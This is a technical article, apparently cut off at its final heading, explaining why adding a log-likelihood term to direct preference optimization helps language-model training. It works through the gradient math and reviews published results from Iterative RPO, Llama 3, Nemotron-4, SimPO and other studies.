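# Why adding a log-likelihood term to direct preference optimization helps in practice

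## Direct preference optimization and the added log-likelihood term

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response in each pair. Training increases the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it.

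Several teams that adopted DPO soon added a second loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the preferred response, which falls as the model gives that response a higher probability. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), and Pang, Yuan and colleagues found the addition crucial when training a model to reason (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024). The benefit seems odd at first, because DPO normally starts from a model that has already learned by imitation.

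### Probabilities, imitation and comparisons

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Such products are tiny. If every token of a 200-token response has probability 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the log-probability is about −45.

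Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by minimizing −log p(y | x), the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of response y given prompt x. For Llama 3, Meta computed this loss only on the response tokens. The responses don't have to come from people, and many of Meta's came from other models.

Preference data carry a different kind of information. A pair consists of a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt. To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and DPO takes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of y₁ beating y₂ depends only on the difference:

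P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. DPO uses the fact that adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. This also means that comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

### From a penalized reward to the DPO loss

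RLHF trains a model p to produce high-reward responses without drifting too far from its starting point, a frozen model called the reference model, p₀. The objective is the average reward of p's responses minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over responses y drawn from p for prompts x, and it grows as p comes to favor responses that p₀ would rarely give. A larger β keeps p closer to p₀.

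This problem has an exact solution. Collect the two parts into one average over p of r − β log(p/p₀), and define

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of p from p\*. The first part does not depend on p, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p = p\*. So the best model is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward.

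Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If p\* is optimal for r, then r must be

r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Put the model in training, p, in place of p\*, and the loss for one pair is

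DPO loss = −log σ(β · margin)

margin = log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))

The implicit reward, β log(p/p₀), is the reward for which the current model would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO has no separate reward model and does not need to sample from the model during training.

The margin measures change since the start of training, so it can be positive even when the model still ranks the rejected response higher. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the reference model puts the chosen response 3 log-units below the rejected one, and training narrows this gap to 1. The margin is then 2, although the rejected response is still more probable. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the chosen response started out less probable in about 45% of pairs,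 even with a reference model that had already gone through another form of preference training.

### What one pair does to the model

Training moves the model's parameters a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that step is proportional to

w · [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)], with w = β · σ(−β · margin)

The symbol ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it most steeply. The step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same weight w. At the start p equals p₀, so the margin is 0 and w is β/2, which is 0.05 at the common setting β = 0.1. At that setting, w falls to about 0.012 at a margin of 20 and to less than 0.001 at a margin of 50, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute very little. Rafailov and colleagues considered this fading weight important because a version of the update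 without it could make the model degenerate.

The loss gives equal weight to raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected response's, but this does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which can grow while both fall, and the two updates act on the same parameters.

Now add the NLL term with a coefficient α. It has no rejected response in it and no reference model. The step becomes

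(w + a) · ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − w · ∇log p(y⁻ | x)

where a is a constant that depends on α. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, stress the consequence: β can only scale DPO's update for a pair, while the added term changes its direction. (Over a batch of many pairs β also affects how much each pair counts, so it can turn the total update somewhat, but it never pushes one response of a pair harder than the other.) The balance also shifts during training. As the margin grows, w shrinks towards zero and a stays put, so the update for a well-separated pair ends up as almost pure imitation of the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, see a danger in this, since nothing in the constant push holds the model near the reference.

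### Summed or averaged

The strength of the added push depends on whether a recipe divides the response's log-probability by its number of tokens n. Some recipes use the log-probability summed over tokens, which gives a = α. Others divide that sum by n, which gives a = α/n, hundreds of times smaller for a response of a few hundred tokens. DPO's own term always uses summed log-probabilities.

Pang and colleagues average the log-likelihood term over the tokens of the chosen response. They tried weights α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with β = 0.1. Cho and colleagues take the same values but write the term as a sum, and conclude that it pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. That is right for a sum, but not for the averaged loss that Pang and colleagues trained with. Liu and colleagues used a sum in their chat experiments and an average in those on mathematics,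 reasoning and code. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a coefficient of 0.2 but no formula. It calls the term similar to that of Pang and colleagues, which suggests an average.

The table works out the weights on the chosen response at the start of training, for a response of 200 tokens.

| Recipe | β | Coefficient of the NLL term | Form | DPO's weight (β/2) | NLL weight (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
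| Pang and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | averaged | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Same values, as analyzed by Cho and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | summed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no formula given | 0.05 | 0.001 if averaged, 0.2 if summed |
| Liu and colleagues, first chat model | 0.01 | 0.005 × β, going by their formula | summed | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and code | 0.5 | 0.2 | averaged | 0.25 | 0.001 |

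In the averaged recipes, then, the log-likelihood term starts out weak relative to DPO's but can later outweigh it. With the values of Pang and colleagues, the two weights become equal at a margin of about 29. If both responses have 200 tokens, an average change of only about 0.07 in each token's log-probability is enough to reach that margin. At a margin of 50, the log-likelihood term's weight is more than seven times DPO's. These weights are only a rough guide to each term's effect, because the gradients they multiply differ in size from one response to another. Still, they show why a value of α means little on its own, and why findings about a summed term with α = 1 may not carry over to an averaged one.

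Two methods share the abbreviation RPO. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, by Pang and colleagues, is usually called Iterative RPO and trains a model in rounds. In each round, the current model writes many solutions to every problem. Those with a correct final answer become chosen responses, and the wrong ones become rejected responses. The next model trains on these pairs with DPO plus the averaged NLL term, using the previous round's model as reference. Liu and colleagues use RPO for Regularized Preference Optimization, which they derived from a theory of learning from incomplete data. In that theory, the added term trains the model to imitate a "baseline policy" (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a model seen as a rule for choosing responses). The baseline may be the chosen responses or some other distribution that the data represent well. When it is the chosen responses,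 the two losses differ only in coefficients and normalization. Other papers call the same objective "DPO+NLL" or "DPO+SFT".

### Why more imitation should not be needed

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the fine-tuned model that produced the responses as DPO's reference model. When that model is unavailable, they first fit one to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood. This is the same objective as the NLL term, applied before DPO instead of alongside it. The timing seems to matter. In the first round of Iterative RPO, fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then running plain DPO gave 60.3% on a test of grade-school mathematics problems, against 73.1% with the term in the loss. The model had generated most of the chosen responses itself, so it was not imitating a better model. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the responses come from other models.

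The KL penalty, the other reason to expect no benefit from a log-likelihood term, is present in DPO only in a weak sense. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the reference model, which would make a further anchor redundant. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, through the presence of the reference model in the loss. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the model itself would write, but DPO samples none and compares p with p₀ only on the two responses in the pair. Any model is also the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so moving p a long way from p₀ does not violate the formula. It only implies very large rewards for the responses p now favors.

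The KL penalty ties the model to the reference model, including its flaws, whereas the NLL term ties it to the responses that people or graders chose. So the NLL term is also not strictly redundant in what it targets, though this leaves open what it contributes.

The usual explanation in the recipes is that the NLL term helps by stopping the probability of the chosen responses from falling. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when this probability falls while the preference loss is also falling. Meta cites preventing this fall as a reason for using the term in Llama 3, along with the more practical reason that it keeps the model's output in the desired format.

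Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to pessimism, because adding the term is equivalent to judging the model by the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which training pushes the model toward responses that have high implicit rewards but about which the data provide little information. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also consider the penalty too weak in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

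The simplest explanation is that the chosen responses are good answers, and the log-likelihood term keeps the model imitating them while it learns from comparisons, so it gets better at producing good answers.

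## Measured gains, and how much of them imitation explains

If the NLL term helps because it adds imitation of good answers, then the gain from training with both losses should roughly equal the sum of the gains from imitation and DPO separately. Pang and colleagues published enough results to check this. They trained the same starting model on three sets of questions by imitation alone, by DPO alone, by one after the other, and by both at once.

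### What Iterative RPO gained

The starting model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition mathematics). A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known answer, regardless of its reasoning. Most ARC questions have four options, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time, and some of the chosen responses for ARC probably contain poor reasoning.

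For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one, and then made ten pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem. They excluded problems without any incorrect solution, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per training round. For ARC and MATH, the first round had about 20,000 and 75,000 pairs, respectively. The GSM8K runs used the settings given earlier, β = 0.1 and an averaged NLL term with a coefficient of 1.

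After one round, the model trained with the log-likelihood term solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems, against 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. It also scored higher on ARC-Challenge (84.8% against 82.8%) and MATH (17.7% against 12.4%).

Only these first-round gaps measure the effect of the term, because Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO for a single round. With the term, accuracy reached 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds, and 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH after three, but the results don't show how plain DPO would have done with fresh data each round. The first-round gaps may also be slightly inflated, because the paper describes a search over four values each of α and β but no separate search for plain DPO. The ARC-Challenge gap is about 23 questions out of 1,172, which could be chance, but the gaps of 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH are too large for that.

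### Adding up the gains

The table gives each method's gain over the starting model, in percentage points. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the first round, the same responses the NLL term uses.

| Test | Starting accuracy | Imitation alone | DPO alone | Sum of the two | Both at once | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | +9.6 | +6.2 | 15.8 | +17.5 | +4.7 |
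| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | +2.0 | +5.0 | 7.0 | +7.0 | +5.7 |
| MATH | 12.5% | +4.3 | −0.1 | 4.2 | +5.2 | −2.0 |

The separate gains nearly add up to the combined one. On GSM8K the combined gain exceeds the sum by 1.7 points, but each of the four scores behind that figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the excess may be due to chance. On a log-odds scale, which suits percentages better, the combined gain is slightly larger than the sum on all three tests.

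Imitation's share of the gain varies a good deal between tests. On MATH, almost all of the gain came from imitation. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses reached 16.8%, and training with both losses reached 17.7%, a difference that sampling error could produce. On ARC-Challenge, most of the gain came from DPO. On GSM8K, both contributed, imitation somewhat more.

The results so far fit the simple explanation that plain DPO lacks a gain that imitation provides, and the NLL term supplies about that much. But additive gains are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If imitation and comparison corrected the same mistakes, that overlap by itself would make their combined gain less than the sum of their separate gains. We can't tell from the totals whether the two correct different mistakes, or whether they overlap and combining them has some further benefit that happens to make up the difference.

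The simple explanation fits the last column of the table less well. If imitation and DPO merely contributed separate gains, it should not matter much whether imitation came before DPO or during it. On ARC-Challenge it did not, as imitation followed by DPO reached 83.5%, close to the 84.8% for both at once. On GSM8K, however, imitation brought the model to 65.2%, and DPO on the same responses then lowered it to 60.3%. On MATH, DPO lowered the score from 16.8% to 10.5%, which is worse than before any training.

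When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses before training with both the DPO and log-likelihood losses, it scored 73.1% on GSM8K, the same as without the extra step. Imitation beforehand adds nothing if the log-likelihood term is in the loss, and on GSM8K and MATH its effect doesn't last if the term is missing, so the imitation has to continue while DPO runs.

Part of the log-likelihood term's benefit on GSM8K and MATH comes from protecting something that DPO would otherwise damage. The obvious candidate is the log-probability of the chosen responses. On GSM8K, it fell during plain DPO, most of all in the model that had just been fine-tuned on those responses, but rose when the term was added.

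More imitation would not have been enough either, since doubling the data raised the GSM8K score of imitation alone from 65.2% to 66.9%, still far below 73.1%. Pang and colleagues offer a likely reason. When they fine-tuned on correct solutions only, the probability of the incorrect ones rose almost as much. The same model wrote both, so a right and a wrong solution to a problem presumably share much of their style and many of their steps. Training with both losses raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the incorrect ones.

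### How good the chosen answers are

Imitation can add much only if the chosen responses are better than what the model usually writes. In Iterative RPO, the chosen responses are the model's own attempts, and they are better in one respect, which is that they solved the problem. In other settings, the difference can be much larger, or there may be none.

*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) covers a case where imitation helped far more than DPO. The researchers trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An AI teacher with extra information about each task corrected the agent's reasoning and actions, and the corrections served as training data. Before this training, the agent succeeded in 68.6% of tasks of a familiar kind. One round of DPO on the corrections raised this to 74.3% with either of two settings of β, while one round of plain imitation raised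 it to 96.4%. KTO, a related method that learns from single responses instead of pairs, reached 87.1% when the researchers gave the undesirable responses zero weight, which makes it close to imitation. They did not train with DPO and imitation together. But DPO with a large enough coefficient on an NLL term should approach the result for imitation, so adding the term on such data would very likely bring a big improvement that was entirely due to imitation.

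In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), even the chosen answers are poor. The researchers started from Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after its supervised fine-tuning. They took the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 62.4, and the MATH score from 31.2 to 40.6. DPO did about a point better on average than SimPO. It is hard to see how imitating a much smaller model could explain these gains. The larger model must have learned from the comparisons which direction to move in, even though neither response was a good example. With such data, an NLL term would pull the model towards the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, and on the imitation account it should do harm. The researchers did not run this experiment,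 which would be a good test of that account.

### Llama 3 and the formatting tokens

Most models that use the term were not trained on problems with checkable answers. Llama 3 is the best-known case. Meta trained it in six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO stage used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, β = 0.1 and an NLL coefficient of 0.2. For each prompt, human annotators compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one over the other. Meta kept only pairs in which the annotators found one response clearly better. Annotators also improved some of the preferred responses by editing them or prompting a model to refine them.

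In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says that the term stabilizes training by keeping the output in the desired format and stopping the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. Meta cites Pang and colleagues and one other group for the second effect. In its account of the DPO recipe, Meta does not compare training with and without the term, so Llama 3 is evidence that a large laboratory found the term worth including, but not of how much it helped.

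Meta made a second change to DPO that also concerns formatting. Llama 3's chat format uses header tokens to mark who is speaking and to whom, and termination tokens to mark where a message or turn ends. These tokens appear in both preferred and rejected responses. Meta found that when they counted in the DPO loss, the model could repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. It hypothesized that tokens common to both responses create a conflicting objective, because training has to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta therefore masked the formatting tokens out of the DPO loss.

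The conflict is easy to see in the update for a single pair. For the token that ends a response, the update contains

w · [∇log p(end | x, chosen text) − ∇log p(end | x, rejected text)]

The two parts don't cancel exactly, because the text before the token differs between the two responses. But a model presumably handles the end of all responses in much the same way, so both parts act largely on the same parameters, one pushing up and the other down.

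The two pushes are also unequal, which can make matters worse. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At the end of a finished answer the termination token may have a probability of 0.99, so the derivative is 0.01 and both pushes start out weak. The upward push weakens further as p approaches 1, while the downward push strengthens as p falls and is fifty times as strong at 0.5 as at 0.99. A small drop in p can therefore lead to larger ones until the pair's weight w fades, and a model that no longer reliably ends its responses will ramble or repeat. The abrupt stops may come from the upward push, if it raises the termination token's score in the middle of responses as well as at the end. This account of what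 Meta saw is plausible, but Meta did not publish an experiment that isolates it.

Masking removes the conflict, but it also means that DPO no longer trains the formatting tokens. Meta describes the mask as applying to the DPO loss. If the NLL term still covers those tokens, it is the only part of the objective that does, which would explain why Meta credits it with keeping the format intact. This benefit would come from imitating a few tokens in each response, and it could matter a good deal in practice while having little to do with the quality of the answers.

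Other developers adopted the whole recipe. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes training TeleChat, a family of Chinese language models, with three rounds of DPO, β = 0.1, an NLL coefficient of 0.2 and masked termination tokens. The report calls the NLL term crucial for performance, but the phrase matches one in Pang and colleagues' paper, which it cites for the claim, and it gives no figures of its own. The company Atla used the term with a coefficient of 1 to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to grade other models' output. According to *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the developers tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but not 0.

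### Nemotron-4 and responses from other models

NVIDIA adopted the term a little before Meta published its recipe, and its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains the choice more fully. During DPO, the NVIDIA team saw the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both drop steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Long training also led to overfitting, and a better score on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench for conversation, usually came with a worse score on another, such as the MMLU test of general knowledge. To mitigate these problems, the team added a weighted SFT loss on the chosen responses to keep the model from drifting far from them. The team thought drift was a particular risk because the reference model had not written those responses.

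The team also recognized the risk of imitating bad responses, so where no correct answer was available to check against, it used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen responses. This left 160,000 examples. The team tried weights between 0.00001 and 0.001 for the SFT loss, and values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003. The report does not specify whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over tokens, which greatly affects its strength relative to DPO. If it is summed, the largest SFT weight would be comparable to DPO's starting weight of β/2, but if it is averaged, the SFT loss would start at no more than about 3% of DPO's weight for a 200-token response.

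NVIDIA published no ablation either, but it published scores after each stage of training. The DPO stage, which included the SFT loss, changed them very little. GSM8K rose from 87.9 to 88.5, a test of instruction following rose from 61.4 to 61.7, and MT-Bench fell from 7.99 to 7.90. The large gains came afterwards, from a different method called Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which accounts for how much better one response is than the other. That stage kept the SFT loss, with a weight of only 0.00001.

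NVIDIA's reason is in tension with the doubt Pang and colleagues expressed about responses from other models. Their own chosen and rejected responses both started out fairly probable under the model, whereas NVIDIA considers the loss especially useful when responses start out improbable. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Pang and colleagues left the question open and NVIDIA answered it with an argument. The argument is reasonable, since the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data. If the model would rarely write anything like them, its behavior elsewhere can change a lot without affecting the loss. But improbable responses are also harder to imitate, and raising their probability may do more harm in other respects. Llama 3 and TeleChat also trained on pairs that include responses from other models, but their developers published no comparison that would settle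 the question.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, came closer to a test. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. One of their datasets was UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mix of other models. They ran DPO with three values of β and combined each with four weights for the NLL loss. To measure quality, they had a reward model compare the answers to 433 prompts with those of competing systems. The NLL loss barely changed quality at settings where it barely changed the likelihood of the chosen responses. At the other settings, a higher likelihood did not guarantee better answers, and the best results often came at a middling level. Higher likelihood did go with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests.

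When the data came from other models, the log-likelihood term controlled how probable the chosen responses were, and the highest probability did not give the best results. That fits neither NVIDIA's expectation nor the simple idea that more imitation of good answers gives better answers. Much may depend on the measure, since factual recall and reward-model scores were best at different settings in the same experiment.

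### What happens as the coefficient grows

The most detailed published sweep of the coefficient comes from *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which aims to stop models from siding with users too readily in personal matters. Given a user's account of a conflict, the model lists the other people the user's actions affect and writes ten possible responses. A frozen copy of the model then judges whether the user and each of those people would accept each response. Responses acceptable to everyone become chosen responses, and those that anyone would veto become rejected ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these pairs with β = 0.1 and the loss of Pang and colleagues, including the average over tokens.

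The researchers tuned α on 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 evaluation prompts that they did not use again. The target was the human endorsement rate of 52.7%, which is the share of human responses that supported what the user had done, among those that took a clear stance on it. They also measured role confusion, in which the model answers as if it were a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings.

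| α | Responses endorsing the user | Role confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Plain DPO hardly changed the model's behavior, judging by the untrained Qwen3-8B, which endorsed users 82.6% of the time on a separate sample of prompts. Nearly all of the change came with the NLL term. At α = 0.5, the value Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose, the model endorsed users at close to the human rate, and at 0.8 it was much harsher than people. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered endorsement by 14 points and quadrupled role confusion. Cho and colleagues had warned that results would be sensitive to α, and these results were, even with the averaged form of the loss.

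The rise in role confusion seems to come from imitation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes it, and the way they collected responses suggests how. To make sure that some responses disagreed with the user, they had the model write some of the ten from the viewpoint of an affected person. Such a response may be acceptable to everyone and so be chosen, even though it is written in the wrong voice. An NLL term raises the probability of the whole text, including the voice. The remedy they found also suggests imitation. They ran one more round of training with the same loss, using responses in an assistant's voice as the chosen ones, and role confusion fell from 26.7% to 4.9% on prompts in which users announced harmful intentions.

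The model seems to pick up whatever the chosen responses contain, wanted or not. The study has no run with imitation alone, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on the chosen responses would have reached the human rate by itself, as it nearly did for MATH in Iterative RPO, or whether the comparisons mattered too.

The same researchers found a case in which the term did not help. They built a second set of pairs from responses that Qwen3-8B had written, and preferred a response if its stance matched that of a human answer to the same prompt. With these pairs, α = 0 worked better than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.6. This is weak evidence against the term, because nothing worked well on that data. After plain DPO, the model's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one in every training pair, but the model still endorsed users 89.4% of the time on general advice questions,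 more often than before training.

### A gain in mathematics and a loss in chat

*SimPO* (2024) reports a trade-off from adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses to the method it introduces. That method, also called SimPO, drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires a minimum gap between the two responses' scores. Adding the SFT loss when training Llama 3 8B Instruct raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1%. But the model did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality in which a judge model compares its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. It also lost about three points each on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and on the ARC science questions. The average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 67.7 to 68.0.

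This tests the term in SimPO, not in DPO. The same paper allows a rougher comparison that includes DPO, because it covers nine preference-training methods on the same models. Four of them (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) have a log-likelihood term for the chosen response in their loss, and the other five (DPO, IPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO) do not. For the two Llama 3 models in the main experiments, the two groups' results do not overlap.

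| Model | Methods | GSM8K accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | Before preference training | 68.7% | 26.0% |
| | Four with a log-likelihood term | 64.6–67.4% | 26.9–31.3% |
| | Five without | 43.9–58.2% | 33.1–44.7% |
| Llama 3 base, after SFT | Before preference training | 46.3% | 6.2% |
| | Four with a log-likelihood term | 44.3–50.0% | 10.8–12.3% |
| | Five without | 22.7–39.3% | 14.2–22.0% |

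With Llama 3 Instruct, every method with the term kept most or all of the model's ability in mathematics but gained less in chat than the methods without it. Plain DPO, which lacks the term, lowered the model's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 49.8% and raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 40.3%. The nine methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the term is responsible. The GSM8K pattern also fails for the two Mistral models in the same paper. RRHF, which has the term, lowered the Mistral base model's score from 28.1% to 4.8%, and all nine methods left Mistral Instruct within about five points of its starting score. But in the direct test, adding the SFT loss to SimPO made Llama 3 Instruct better at mathematics and worse at chat, which fits the pattern.

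The mathematics results mean something different here than in Iterative RPO, where the chosen responses were correct solutions to problems like those in the test, so a model could learn mathematics by imitating them. The preference data in the SimPO experiments mainly concern helpfulness in general conversation, and even with the SFT loss the model scored below the 68.7% it had reached before preference training. The model lost less of the mathematics it already knew but learned none from the chosen responses. For Llama 3 Instruct, the model had written those responses itself, so imitating them largely kept it as it was, which would limit both the damage and the gains in chat.

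*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of how preference training weakens a model's other abilities, names the added loss for this role, calling it an "SFT retention term". The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO that averages over tokens, using β = 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5 on the added loss. They describe the loss as an anchor for the likelihood of the chosen responses. Even with this term, the model got worse at some tasks.

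## Why the likelihood of chosen responses falls during training

The NLL term is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, which is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss also does not determine how the probabilities of other responses change. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can improve equally on this loss while moving probability in very different ways.

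Whether the fall matters depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when those responses are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same answer in different words, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

The DPO loss allows the likelihood of the chosen response to fall, but this does not explain why it falls, because the loss pushes the chosen response's log-likelihood up as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's down.

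### Separate and shared parameters

Suppose a model had a separate adjustable score, or logit, for every possible response, and turned the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A DPO step would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected response's logit by the same amount and leave the others alone. The chosen response would have to become more probable. For a small step, its log-probability changes per unit of learning rate by

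w · (1 − p(y⁺ | x) + p(y⁻ | x))

which cannot be negative. So a DPO step can lower the chosen response only if responses share parameters, as they do in any real language model, where the same network computes every score.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when sharing leads to a fall. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes them, per unit of learning rate, by

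chosen: w · (|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: w · (g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²)

In the first line, |g⁺|² is the effect of pushing the chosen response up, and g⁺·g⁻ is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. The chosen response becomes less likely when the side effect is larger, which can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses may become more likely instead. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall.

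### A worked example

For example, a model might represent a prompt by a hidden vector of two numbers and have three possible single-token responses, A, B and C. Each response's logit is the dot product of the hidden vector and that response's output weights, which are (1, 0) for A, (2, −1) for B and (0, 2) for C. The hidden vector is initially about (−4.28, −2.48), which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Only the hidden vector is trainable. A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. Training uses β = 0.1 and starts at the reference model, so w is 0.05.

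The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the hidden vector is that response's output weights minus the probability-weighted average of all three responses' weights, which is (0.8, 0.5). This gives (0.2, −0.5) for A and (1.2, −1.5) for B. These gradients point in almost the same direction, but B's is more than three times as long. Their inner product, 0.99, is larger than the squared length of A's gradient, 0.29, so A's log-probability falls.

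The table shows the change in each log-probability per unit of learning rate. For comparison, the first row is for a model with the same probabilities but separate logits.

| Model and loss | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (untrained) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logits, DPO | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Shared hidden vector, DPO | −0.035 | −0.135 | +0.115 | +0.100 |
| Shared, DPO + NLL term, α = 0.12 | 0.000 | −0.016 | +0.006 | +0.016 |
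| Shared, DPO + NLL term, α = 0.16 | +0.011 | +0.023 | −0.031 | −0.012 |

The margin improves equally in both DPO rows, but with the shared hidden vector the probability goes to C, which appears in no comparison. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of A's output weights minus B's, (−1, 1), which is away from A and towards C.

An NLL coefficient of about 0.12 stops A's likelihood from falling. For one-token responses, summing and averaging the NLL over tokens give the same result. But the NLL term also raises B's likelihood because the two responses have very similar gradients, and the margin's growth drops from 0.10 to about 0.016. With a coefficient above about 0.14, B's likelihood rises faster than A's and the margin shrinks.

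DPO's effect on the likelihood of the chosen response and the NLL term's effect on the margin are both proportional to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻, so they have the same sign whatever the particular numbers are. Whenever a DPO step on a pair would lower the likelihood of the chosen response, the NLL term for that pair reduces its margin.

The example holds the output weights fixed. If they were trainable at the same learning rate, they would raise A by about 0.61, far more than the 0.035 it loses through the hidden vector. In a real network, the hidden vector depends on many layers and can change a lot in one step, so experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

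### Output weights and the direction of the shift

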